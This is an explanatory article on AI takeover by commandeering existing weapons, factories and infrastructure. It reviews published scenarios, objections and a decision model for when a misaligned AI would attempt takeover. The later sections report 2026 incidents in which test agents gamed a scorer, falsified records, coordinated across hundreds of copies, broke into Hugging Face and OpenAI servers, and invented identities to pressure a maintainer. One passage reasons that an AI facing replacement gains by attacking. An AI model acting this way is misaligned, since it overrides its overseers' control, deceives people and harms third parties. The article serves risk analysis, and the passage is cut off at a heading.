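# AI takeover by commandeering existing weapons, factories and infrastructure

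## What it means for an AI to commandeer existing force

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold power that humans can no longer take back. People who study the possibility mostly worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. A misaligned AI would start with no army or industry, so it might try to take over existing missiles, drones, power stations and factories instead of making its own. Commandeering means gaining control of equipment, facilities or forces that others built, by breaking into computers or by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge.

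Commandeering would lead to a takeover only if it gave the AI decisive force, meaning enough to defeat or deter everyone who could still resist. An AI that captured a single warship would be dangerous for a while and would then very probably lose it. How many weapons an AI would need depends on what everyone else still has in working order.

An AI can be misaligned without malice. Developers may specify a goal that only approximates what they meant, or a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot.

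The concern is about highly capable AI systems with goals that weapons or factories would help them achieve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that extra resources could help a system reach a goal unrelated to power, but argues that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. Whether future systems will seek power is a separate question from what they could get if they tried. Hacked utilities, captured arsenals and failed coups offer some evidence on the second, narrower question.

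The words "no longer take back" make this definition strict. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more loosely, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference between those two outcomes, and a takeover is the "impossible" kind. If an AI captured a country's power grid and humans won it back after a month of fighting, that would be a catastrophe but not a takeover. A takeover also need not kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future while people go on living, even in material comfort.

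### Seizing, building and handover

An AI could gain control of force in three ways. It could seize existing weapons, factories and infrastructure. It could build new capacity, such as robot factories and the weapons they produce. Or people could willingly give it control because it is useful, in which case it would not need to seize anything.

Researchers similarly distinguish active from passive loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the passive kind as people delegating important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing the same and because they trust the results. In the active kind, AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it. Seizure is active by definition, while handover is mostly passive. Handover can also be abrupt and deliberate, though, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global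 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that humans could cause a loss of control by choosing to release highly autonomous systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a version in which military and government leaders stay in command but replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. If those systems later proved misaligned, they would already control the state's weapons.

Seizure and handover are hard to separate in practice. Suppose an air force lets an AI schedule aircraft maintenance, and the AI uses its network access to send orders to the aircraft themselves. The AI has then commandeered the aircraft, although the air force handed over only the scheduling. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a deployment that bear on this: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI with broad permissions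 needs to seize less additional control. Bengio and colleagues also warn that organisations may feel pressure to skimp on restrictions that cost money or take time.

Seizure deserves separate study mainly because it could give humans much less warning. An AI that had to build its own industrial base would need someone to buy land, order machine tools, connect the site to the grid and hire contractors. This work is slow and hard to hide, so humans would have months or years to notice and object. If existing weapons and plants are enough for decisive force, the AI can skip that construction. The warning time then shrinks to the interval between the first intrusion and the first use, and a well-hidden intrusion could leave no warning at all.

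An AI could also combine the two routes. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could "piggyback on human infrastructure". It would take control of human-built industrial machines and use existing robots to build better robot factories, until it no longer depended on anything human. The AI would have to keep human industry running only until a replacement was ready. That makes the task easier, but someone would still have to operate and supply the old plants in the meantime, possibly for years. The argument also assumes that taking control is the easy part, which has not been established.

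### Agents, control systems and isolated networks

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent carries out many-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. It runs a program or sends a message, looks at the result and picks the next step. An agent's abilities depend as much on its tools and permissions as on its model. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, being able to describe an action in text does not make a system able to perform it. For example, an agent that can read a database but not write to it cannot change the records directly, although a person who trusts its advice may change them on its behalf.

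Industrial control systems are the computers that open valves, trip breakers (large switches that cut an electrical circuit) and run machines in plants and utilities. Sensors report temperatures, pressures and voltages, controllers adjust the equipment, and operators watch on screens and step in when something looks wrong. Because these systems control physical equipment, a bad command can move something heavy or hot, rather than just destroy a file as it might on an office computer.

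An isolated network is a group of computers with no connection to the internet or to other networks. Owners isolate their most sensitive equipment so that an intruder elsewhere cannot connect to it directly. Isolation is often less complete than it looks, because people have to bring in repairs, updates and data from outside. An intruder can also still reach the staff through their phones and home email. AI developers also use isolation to keep an AI in. Bengio and colleagues call this sandboxing, which means limiting an AI system's internet access or file permissions so that it cannot directly affect the outside world.

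### Four conditions for holding an asset

Getting into a computer is a long way from having a weapon or a factory at one's disposal. Four conditions cover most of the distance:

- Access is being able to reach a system or the people who run it.
- Command is being able to give orders that the system or its crew will carry out. Some systems demand proof of authority, such as the code for a permissive action link, a lock inside a nuclear weapon.
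- Operation is having the people, machines and know-how that make the asset work. Part of the know-how may be tacit knowledge, which workers have from practice and nobody has written down.
- Endurance is keeping the asset supplied, repaired and in hand while others try to retake or destroy it.

These conditions are a device for comparing cases as unlike as a hacked substation and a military coup, not an established theory. Published lists divide the subject differently. Sienicki and Sienicki name capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards, and they decline to weight these factors or turn them into a probability. Their list mostly describes the AI and the barriers around it, whereas the four conditions describe what the AI is trying to take. For example, "persistence" refers to the AI's own continuity, through stored memory or services that keep running,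 while "endurance" refers to fuel, spare parts and defences. An AI could have a great deal of persistence and no endurance, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that cognitive capability does not automatically confer physical or institutional power.

Stealing an airliner illustrates the conditions. A thief needs a way into the aircraft, working controls, someone who can fly it, and then fuel and runways while the authorities pursue it. In August 2018, a Horizon Air employee took an empty turboprop from Seattle-Tacoma airport, flew it over Puget Sound and died when it crashed on a small island.

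The airline worker had access to the plane because of his job. *Authorities probe how airline employee could steal plane* (La Corte and Ridler, 2018) reported that he had worked for Horizon for three and a half years and had clearance to be among aircraft, so the airport security that kept strangers out did not stop him. The plane was in a maintenance area (Heffron, 2018, *FBI seeks motive after airline worker steals plane and then crashes it*). He evidently had command of the plane too, since nothing on board prevented the take-off.

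The thief's ability to operate the plane is surprising. Officials knew of no pilot's licence, and Air Transport World described him as having no flying experience, yet he stayed in the air for more than an hour. He had searched online for flight videos (Ho, *Seattle plane thief searched online for flight videos*). Whatever he learned from them, he could operate the plane well enough to take off and fly without formal training, so we should be cautious about assuming that complex machines are useless to outsiders. The case is still limited evidence that outsiders can use them, because the flight ended in a crash and landing is a large part of what pilots train for.

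The flight provides the least evidence about how long someone can keep a stolen aircraft. It lasted 73 minutes, and the FBI concluded that the final descent was intentional (Anchorage Daily News, 2018), so nobody knows how much longer the man could have kept the plane. Two air force F-15 fighters pursued it but had no part in the crash, according to *'Suicidal male' steals plane, crashes near Seattle airport* (Walker, 2018). To keep the plane, he would have needed a runway whose owners would leave him alone, then fuel, mechanics and parts, and a way to deal with the fighters. Each of these depends on other people's cooperation or on force he did not have.

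The conditions depend on one another, so their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. An intruder who persuades a pilot gets access, command and much of operation in one step, whereas one who breaks into the aircraft's computers still has to find someone or something to fly it. Persuasion can therefore achieve more than hacking where an asset depends on a crew, while hacking achieves the most where the asset needs few people. A persuaded crew could also change their minds, so the AI would have to keep them persuaded.

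An AI would face these conditions somewhat differently from a human thief, because developers can run many copies of one model at once. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that around 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were probably running in August 2025. Even with a fraction of that number, a misaligned AI would have plenty of copies to plan, write code and make phone calls. But it would still need robots under its control or people willing to help with physical work, such as carrying fuel to a generator or replacing a worn bearing.

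### Disabling, directing and holding

An intruder can disable an asset, direct it, or hold it. Disabling it means stopping it from working for its owner. Directing it means making it do what the intruder chooses, and holding it means continuing to direct it while the owner tries to get it back. Someone who slashed the plane's tyres on the airport ramp would have disabled it. The Horizon employee directed it for 73 minutes but never came close to holding it.

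Disabling is the easiest of the three. It requires access, often just a single order, and much less understanding of the machine, since a person can stop a power station without knowing how to run one. Many intrusions only disable. Criminals who use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can halt a company's work for days, but locking an electricity supplier's files does not let them decide where the electricity goes. News reports may say a utility was hacked whether its office files were locked or its power station was commandeered, but only the commandeered power station would give an AI something to use.

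Disabling systems can still contribute to a takeover. The force an AI needs depends on what its opponents can use against it, so an AI that already controlled some working weapons would need fewer of them if it could disable everyone else's. The threat of another attack might also make a government give in, at least for as long as the government believed the threat. Both advantages fade as owners repair their systems. Bringing down a power grid could also harm the AI itself if the computers it runs on depend on that grid for electricity and cooling.

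How long an AI must stay in control of a captured asset depends on the asset. A missile needs directing for only minutes, and no one can retake it once it has hit. A power grid is useful to its captor only while it keeps running, and a factory produces very little in its first hour under new control. For weapons, most of the difficulty is therefore in gaining access and command, and endurance matters less for a single strike. For industry, most of the difficulty is in keeping it running, because even a captor that gained full access on the first day would still have to find workers, parts and power every day after that. A single strike is also seldom decisive, because it leaves the survivors armed and with strong reason to start shutting down computers.

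## Published takeover scenarios and the case against them

Published takeover scenarios differ mainly in who makes the machines that overpower humanity. In some, an AI makes most of them itself, starting from computers it has hacked or rented. In others, people make the machines and put the AI in charge of them. Stealing an arsenal is usually only one of several options.

### A headquarters that humans cannot shut down

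Holden Karnofsky describes a secretive build-up in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes for the sake of argument that AIs with roughly human abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they would win. He thinks they could, even without being superintelligent, because there could be so many of them.

He estimates their number by assuming that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The computing power used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, which is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. Both inputs are guesses about an AI arriving around 2036. *If Anyone Builds It* estimated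 200,000 copies of GPT-5 for August 2025, less than a thousandth as many.

Even hundreds of millions of copies would be vulnerable if they all ran in a few data centres, since humans could switch those off or bomb them. The AIs in Cold Takes therefore need what Karnofsky calls a headquarters, a place where they can run servers and factories safely. They could get one and use it as follows:

1. The AIs mostly behave well at first, while companies make more of them and give them more to do.
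2. Some of them recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later. The allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. Other AIs might secretly take over their own company's servers and fake the work they are supposed to be doing.
3. The headquarters earns money, buys more computers, and builds factories and robots. It eventually becomes dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack it.
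4. AIs elsewhere join in. Together they overpower humans with weapons they have built, or break into computers worldwide and disable or take control of other people's equipment.

Commandeering matters at the start of this plan, when the AIs need servers, and possibly at the end, when they might turn human weapons against their owners. In between, the AIs mostly buy and build. Buying makes it easier for them to keep operating, because the police have no obvious reason to raid a site that legally belongs to a human. But it also requires the slow, visible construction that seizure was supposed to avoid.

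Karnofsky expects that humans would see some warning signs but doubts that they would act in time. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning. The comparison fits software better than factories. Revolutionaries can assemble overnight because they already exist, whereas the AIs would have to make their robots or get them from somebody.

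If Anyone Builds It proposes that an AI could shorten the middle of its plan by using human industry. The AI could also use existing DNA synthesis laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. The website adds that once AIs are smart enough to take over with a million copies, a million copies will soon be running. This is plausible for software, which costs little to copy, but heavy machinery takes much longer to produce. The F-35 fighter took well over a decade to get from design to large-scale production, and a good part of that time was spent building aircraft and flying them to find faults. A very capable AI might need fewer tests and make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to wait for metal parts to be made.

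### Waiting for people to hand over control

A patient AI could wait for humans to build what it needs. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes such an AI. Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, defends this scenario in *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, by comparing it with quicker methods. An AI that killed everyone with a disease would soon lose its data centres, because nobody would remain to run the power stations. Self-replicating molecular machines could do that work instead, but they may be physically impossible. An AI that waited would not have to accept its own destruction or depend on such machines.

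In Alexander's account, the AI behaves much like today's systems. Some researchers find worrying signs, but the developer fears losing to China and releases the AI after only six more weeks of safety work. The AI takes most jobs and advises those who still work. Armies replace soldiers with drones, and factories replace workers with robots, which make more robots under the AI's supervision. Eventually robots outnumber people and the supply chain from mine to data centre runs without human labour. The AI turns on humans only at that point, when it already has access, command, operation and endurance and has had to commandeer almost nothing.

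*Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a similar conclusion about power grids, finance and the internet. MIRI tries to persuade governments and developers to stop before AI becomes too powerful to control, though the essay belongs to a series in which authors speak only for themselves. It argues that people will connect the most powerful AI to everything because doing so works. For example, an investment firm that studies each of its AI's recommendations will make far fewer trades than a rival that follows its AI blindly. Once the AIs reliably outperform human traders, the rival will earn much more.

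The essay also argues that humans would struggle to take back control. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and only 100 without it, switching the AI off means letting 100 more people die each week. People also resist much smaller sacrifices. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights.

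A tribute to an inventor is weak evidence about how people behave in an emergency. In 2020 governments closed schools and much of the economy because of a virus, but they acted at different times and with different severity, and their citizens argued about it throughout. This supports a more modest version of MIRI's claim, which is that humans can accept a very expensive shutdown if they believe the danger is real, but probably can't agree on one quickly while experts still dispute the danger. An AI that gave no clear sign of hostility would prolong that dispute.

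The investment example also fits trading firms much better than armies. A trading firm learns every day how much money its caution costs, but a peacetime army may go decades without fighting an equal opponent, so a general who refuses to automate can be wrong for a long time before anyone finds out. Competition is therefore likely to put AI in charge of trading desks and warehouses well before tanks. An AI could end up running much of an economy while people still controlled the weapons.

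### Rival states

An AI that captured a single government would get that country's arsenal. It might do this by becoming the adviser whom a weak leader always follows, or by helping conspirators into office. Its orders would then reach soldiers through the normal chain of command. Officers in charge of nuclear forces are wary of connecting them to anything a hacker could reach, so taking over the government may be easier than breaking into the weapons. The AI would also get land, mines and factories. It could build robots there, first to run the existing machines and later to make more robots.

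Other countries would still have their armies and nuclear weapons, however, so the AI would be far from having decisive force. It would be most vulnerable while it had too few robots to replace its human workers. Even if the build-up took only a year, foreign intelligence agencies would have that year to notice the construction sites and the orders for machinery. A human figurehead could hide that the AI was in charge, but not that the country was re-equipping its whole industry. But foreign governments might mistake the build-up for an ordinary arms race and automate their own forces instead of attacking.

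The AI could try to capture several governments at once, but methods that work in one political system may fail in another. A dictator's trusted adviser can redirect a whole state, while a prime minister's adviser has to contend with a parliament, courts and the next election. The captures would also have to happen close together, because the first one discovered would alert the other governments.

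Deterrence might protect an AI while it built up its strength. Karnofsky notes on Cold Takes that countries hesitate to attack many fairly small states because those states could do damage in return, and an AI's headquarters could have the same protection. But an AI that was safe inside one country would only have reached a standoff, with people still governing themselves everywhere else. Rival states might also try to deter the AI, for example by threatening its data centres. In *We're all going to die?*, an essay from October 2026, a political scientist doubts that nuclear deterrence theory applies here, since deterrence requires the capacity to hurt the opponent, and points out that threats work on states but much less well on terrorist groups. An AI whose computers were all in one known country would resemble a state in this respect, but one with copies hidden around the world would have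 less to lose from any single strike.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes how the rivals could stop being an obstacle. Once one country's forces rely on AI, other countries need AI to defend themselves, until every military depends on it completely. Developers are likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways, so a flaw in training could make several of them misaligned at once. The AIs running the American and Chinese militaries might then cooperate against both governments, even if they had different goals. *AI 2027* includes such a deal. Karnofsky gives a similar answer to people who expect a balance of power among AIs to keep humans safe. He thinks safety depends on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of the humans.

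The deal between the AIs is less certain than the dependence. Each AI would have to trust the other to keep its word after the humans had lost, when no authority could enforce the deal. Either could also reveal the plan to its own government in the hope of better treatment. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander raises the possibility of bargaining with some AIs against others, but leaves the question open. It's also hard to see how two AIs could negotiate secretly through military networks whose owners try hard to keep foreigners out, unless the people running those networks had already left security to the AIs.

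Cotra also considers a version with no deal. Leading AI companies are currently within a few months of each other. If AI sped up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability, and the weaker systems could no longer protect anyone from the strongest one. Governments might then have to rely on a company's AI for protection against that same AI. Cotra worries mostly about the company's power, since its AI might obey the chief executive instead of the ordinary chain of command. A misaligned AI in the same position would have the same advantage, and rival states' defences would be out of date.

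### Steckler's objections

Most of these scenarios need armed forces to give AI far more control than it has now. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US Army, doubts that armed forces will do so. He thinks that AI agents escaping from test environments and hacking companies deserve serious concern, but he doesn't think they are early steps towards the military overthrow of governments.

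He divides the possible takeovers into three routes, which an AI could combine:

- The AI takes control of existing weapons, most often drones and other systems that the armed forces have already handed over to AI.
- It makes its own weapons, in factories that it builds or captures, or with the help of people it has persuaded.
- It gets the armed forces to stand down, by threatening or persuading their leaders, or by controlling something so dangerous that nobody dares to fight back.

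Steckler focuses on whether people would hand over the weapons. The US military is enormous, and most of its equipment needs crews and has no internet connection. The military also changes slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete, and the Defense Department used 1970s 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Competing budgets and bureaucratic interests would also slow the military's adoption of AI, and meanwhile the world would become more alert to the danger.

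These examples are better evidence about peacetime than about war. The US Army gave up its mounted units within a few years of entering the Second World War, because the fighting settled whether to keep them after decades of reports had failed to. A long war between major powers could speed the adoption of AI in the same way. Slow adoption also delays a handover without ruling it out. Alexander explicitly lets sceptics move his date to later in the century, and the patient AI in his scenario loses little by waiting. Steckler's better reply is that humans would see smaller failures during those decades and learn from them, and might build weapons that AI cannot fire alone.

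An AI that tried to make its own weapons or persuade armies to follow it would face other obstacles. A factory needs suppliers, and governments can freeze its accounts or blockade the territory it stands on. Past leaders usually won the loyalty of armies partly through personal presence and a record of success. An AI that communicated by text and video might need a human front man, who could then change sides or demand a larger share of the power. Persuasion might still work, but the AI would have to keep many people cooperating for a long time.

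Steckler accepts that an AI might get past any single obstacle, but he thinks takeover is improbable by default because the AI would have to get past all of them. He calls this "compounding unlikelihood".

### How the probabilities combine

Suppose an AI that wants power needs five things: access, command, operation, endurance, and a way of dealing with rival states. If it has an independent 50% chance of achieving each, its chance of achieving all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. The compounding argument is attractive because it produces a low probability even though no single step is unlikely.

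The 50% is an illustration, because there are no past AI takeovers to estimate it from. *We're all going to die?* makes this complaint about the percentages AI executives give for human extinction, which express how confident somebody feels but which people read like lottery odds. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends looking closely at the assumptions and mathematics behind such figures. Here the result depends heavily on the assumptions, all of which are invented for the table below.

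| Illustrative assumptions | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt, five independent steps at 50% each | 3% |
| One attempt, five independent steps at 80% each | 33% |
| Three independent routes, each with five steps at 50% | 9% |
| Ten independent attempts, each with five steps at 50% | 27% |
| One attempt, five steps that average 50% but share a cause | 30% |
| Unlimited attempts, but humans end them after half of all failures | 6% |

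The shared cause makes the most difference for a single attempt at these average odds. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI is far more skilled than the people defending against it. A skilled AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and an unskilled one 10% of the time. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance of success. But the skilled AI gets through all five steps 59% of the time and the unskilled one almost never does, so the overall chance is about 30%, nearly ten times the figure for independent steps.

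Steckler's obstacles plausibly share causes like this. If AI becomes extremely useful, armies will have more reason to rely on it, and the same abilities will help it deceive people and run factories. So the obstacles are likely to be either mostly passable or mostly not, and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives too low a figure. But a shared cause can also work against the AI. A frightening incident, for example, could persuade governments to tighten security everywhere, which would make every step harder.

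Repeated attempts help the AI only if it survives its failures. If it makes ten independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. But if each failure has a 50% chance of leading humans to discover the AI and stop it for good, even unlimited attempts give it only about a 6% chance. Detection therefore removes most of the benefit of trying again, provided that humans recognise what happened. If they mistake a failed attempt for ordinary crime or a software fault, the AI may learn more from it than they do. Trying again also does little for an AI that is too weak. In the example with a shared cause, ten attempts would raise the total chance of success to about 50%, and more attempts would not raise it further because the unskilled AI would keep failing.

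Compounding can also work against the defenders. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that human control has to succeed every time, while "the AI only has to win once". If the chance of a successful takeover were 1% a year, the chance over a century would be 63%. The 1% figure is illustrative too, and the calculation assumes that it never changes. In practice, humans would lower the annual chance by repairing weaknesses as they found them, but raise it by giving AI more to control.

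The compounding argument works well against a detailed story, such as one in which a particular AI captures a particular country and then builds robots underground. It is much weaker against takeover in general, because only one of many possible stories has to come true. Steckler's evidence that armies change slowly is more persuasive, because it suggests that one important step is difficult for every AI that depends on it.

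### When an AI that might fail would try

The odds of success also affect whether an AI would attempt a takeover. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that classic arguments about AI risk rely on an AI so capable that it could take over very easily, by many different methods. Such an AI would need only a slight preference for power to try. Carlsmith asks what changes if the AI could fail.

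He treats the AI as choosing between its best plan for takeover and its best plan that doesn't involve takeover. In symbols, the AI attempts a takeover if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > N

Here p is the AI's own estimate of its chance of success. S is how much it values success, minus how much it dislikes what it must do along the way. F is how much it values the outcome of a failed attempt, and N is how much it values its best alternative. An AI that prefers success to failure should try only if p is greater than (N − F) / (S − F).

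In a later essay, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Even if she succeeds, she will have to hide abroad under another name, and she dislikes lying and stealing. If she likes her job and dreads getting caught, an even chance isn't nearly good enough, though a colleague who hated the job and had few scruples might take it.

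The chance of success an AI needs before attempting a takeover depends heavily on its best alternative. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI and failure 0. If its best alternative is worth 60, it needs at least a 60% chance of success. If the alternative is worth only 2, a 2% chance is enough, so even the 3% from the compounding argument would justify an attempt. But if failure is worth −50, perhaps because humans would retrain the AI to oppose its present goals, the required chance rises from 2% to about 35%.

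People disagree about how much an AI would value cooperating with humans. One reader who replied to Carlsmith's essay expects the value to be very close to zero, because the AI's goals and ours would hardly overlap. Matthew Barnett, who also replied, stresses the drawbacks of violent takeover and says AIs might do better by gaining power lawfully. He adds that people's values already differ, yet violent attempts to seize everything are much rarer than they would be if such differences were enough to cause them.

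Barnett's comparison is reassuring about AIs that are roughly as strong as their opponents. Most people who tried to conquer their neighbours would lose, so their restraint is weak evidence that an AI would hold back if it would probably win. His peaceful alternative could also end in an AI takeover, if AIs lawfully acquired enough power. Barnett considers this outcome much better than a violent takeover, and not very bad in itself.

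Takeover is also less attractive if it damages what the AI wants to capture. Carlsmith compares being handed a flourishing kingdom with having to destroy it with nuclear weapons in order to take it. An AI that needs working power stations and chip factories would lose much of the benefit if it wrecked them in the fighting. Suppose the damage cut the value of success from 100 to 40, with failure worth 0 and the alternative worth 20. The minimum chance of success that would justify an attempt would rise from 20% to 50%. Sharing power with a rival country's AI would have a similar effect, since each would get less of what it wanted. That bargain solves the problem of rival states, but it makes takeover less attractive to both AIs unless it improves their chances enough to compensate.

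Training an AI to dislike deception or harming people would also make a successful takeover worth less to it. A sufficiently powerful AI might get around this by finding a method that its training didn't cover. But Carlsmith suggests that if an AI has few methods available, even fairly imprecise training might be enough to block them. Such training could help against commandeering in particular, because nearly every way of capturing weapons involves deceiving or threatening somebody. It would help less against a handover, in which an AI could do honest work for years before it had to do anything it was averse to.

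An AI that doesn't attack now may still attack later. If it expects people to give it more control every year, it has good reason to wait, because its chances of success are improving. If its developer is about to replace it, it gains little by waiting or by staying obedient. The penalty for failure may not deter it, because the developer was going to shut it down anyway. N and F are then almost equal, and a small chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. The first attempts might therefore come from systems that face replacement and are unlikely to succeed, while more capable systems that don't face replacement show no sign of wanting power.

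## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the agents' assigned work. Nobody had told the agents to attack these organisations, so the incidents are better evidence about commandeering by AI than crimes in which a person directs the software. But the agents in the best-documented cases were trying to pass a test, and they lost little of value to them when their access ended.

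### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

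The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs, because the flaw did not lead to the data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. But agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered one another while doing so. About 1,200 agents came to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

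The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work to others. The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test results, because the group would learn from the failure.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in the break-in. Hugging Face had earlier believed that they wanted to steal the test solutions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). As far as METR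 could tell, OpenAI was not running the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

METR counted 533 agents that were already established on the message board when the attack began. Over 90% of them took part, most within hours. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating. For a takeover, their readiness to join matters more than their trivial motive, because it means one agent could recruit hundreds of others to its idea in a morning, without threats or payment.

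METR's account of the motive is weaker because it relies on analysis by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators used the model because the records were far too long for three people to read. METR saw no sign that the model lied but could not rule this out. About 7% of the records also contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests of whether they could fool the scorer.

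### What the agents reached and how they lost it

The agents had obtained Hugging Face credentials by 10 July, and on the afternoon of 11 July they began running their own commands on its systems. According to OpenAI, they eventually ran commands on 41 of the workers that process the site's datasets. They took full control of at least one underlying machine, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and its internal messaging service. They went from access to a single worker to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

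Hugging Face later estimated that the agents were inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, in an article skybrian excerpted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The attack was at full strength for much less time. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR had picked out as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs.

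The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. They put up little resistance. One agent mistook the lockout for an overload and decided to wait for the service to recover, while another posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

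Hugging Face used language models to pick out the intrusion from routine alerts, then to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacking agents' actions in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to handle the attack data, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers. If an AI tried to keep control of a captured network, defenders could also use AI to work at machine speed, provided they had a model that would not refuse the task.

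### The agents' hold on OpenAI's own servers

The agents controlled some of OpenAI's own computers for longer than they controlled anything at Hugging Face. On 26 June, agents in an earlier run gained administrator access to an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it for about eight days, until their heavy traffic crashed it. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it with a fresh copy and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the following evening, agents had set up a new message board on the replacement.

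Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents had been leaving each other messages on a message board since May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance.

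On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut its attackers out, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier intrusions and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. Agents then gained control of a larger group of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI noticed the unusual activity that day and, the next day, connected it with Hugging Face's disclosure.

This time OpenAI cleaned up much more thoroughly. It removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, began rebuilding the compromised cluster and blocked the test from running. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack. The agents' access had outlasted individual agents and one incomplete repair, so it was more durable than the Hugging Face episode alone would suggest. But it lasted only until OpenAI understood what was happening, because the models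 ran on OpenAI's computers and the company could turn them off.

### Other intrusions and a pressured maintainer

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Steckler also mentions agents probing government websites, which falls far short of controlling them.

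The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident from 25 to 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. In 10 of the 122 test runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

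Some of the agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They then invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). If the maintainer had given in, the code might have reached everyone who installed the software, without the agents having to break into any of their computers.

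The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper as quoted by Willison (2026). Failure in one test is weak evidence of how easily people give in to such pressure, and trials designed to measure AI persuasion are better evidence. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. That could explain why an agent went to the wrong website, but it is a poor explanation for inventing people to deceive a stranger.

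Cyber Daily reported that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and began investigating within an hour. AISI then ended the tests and quarantined the computers involved. The activity had started three days before AISI noticed it.

### Simulated companies and industrial plants

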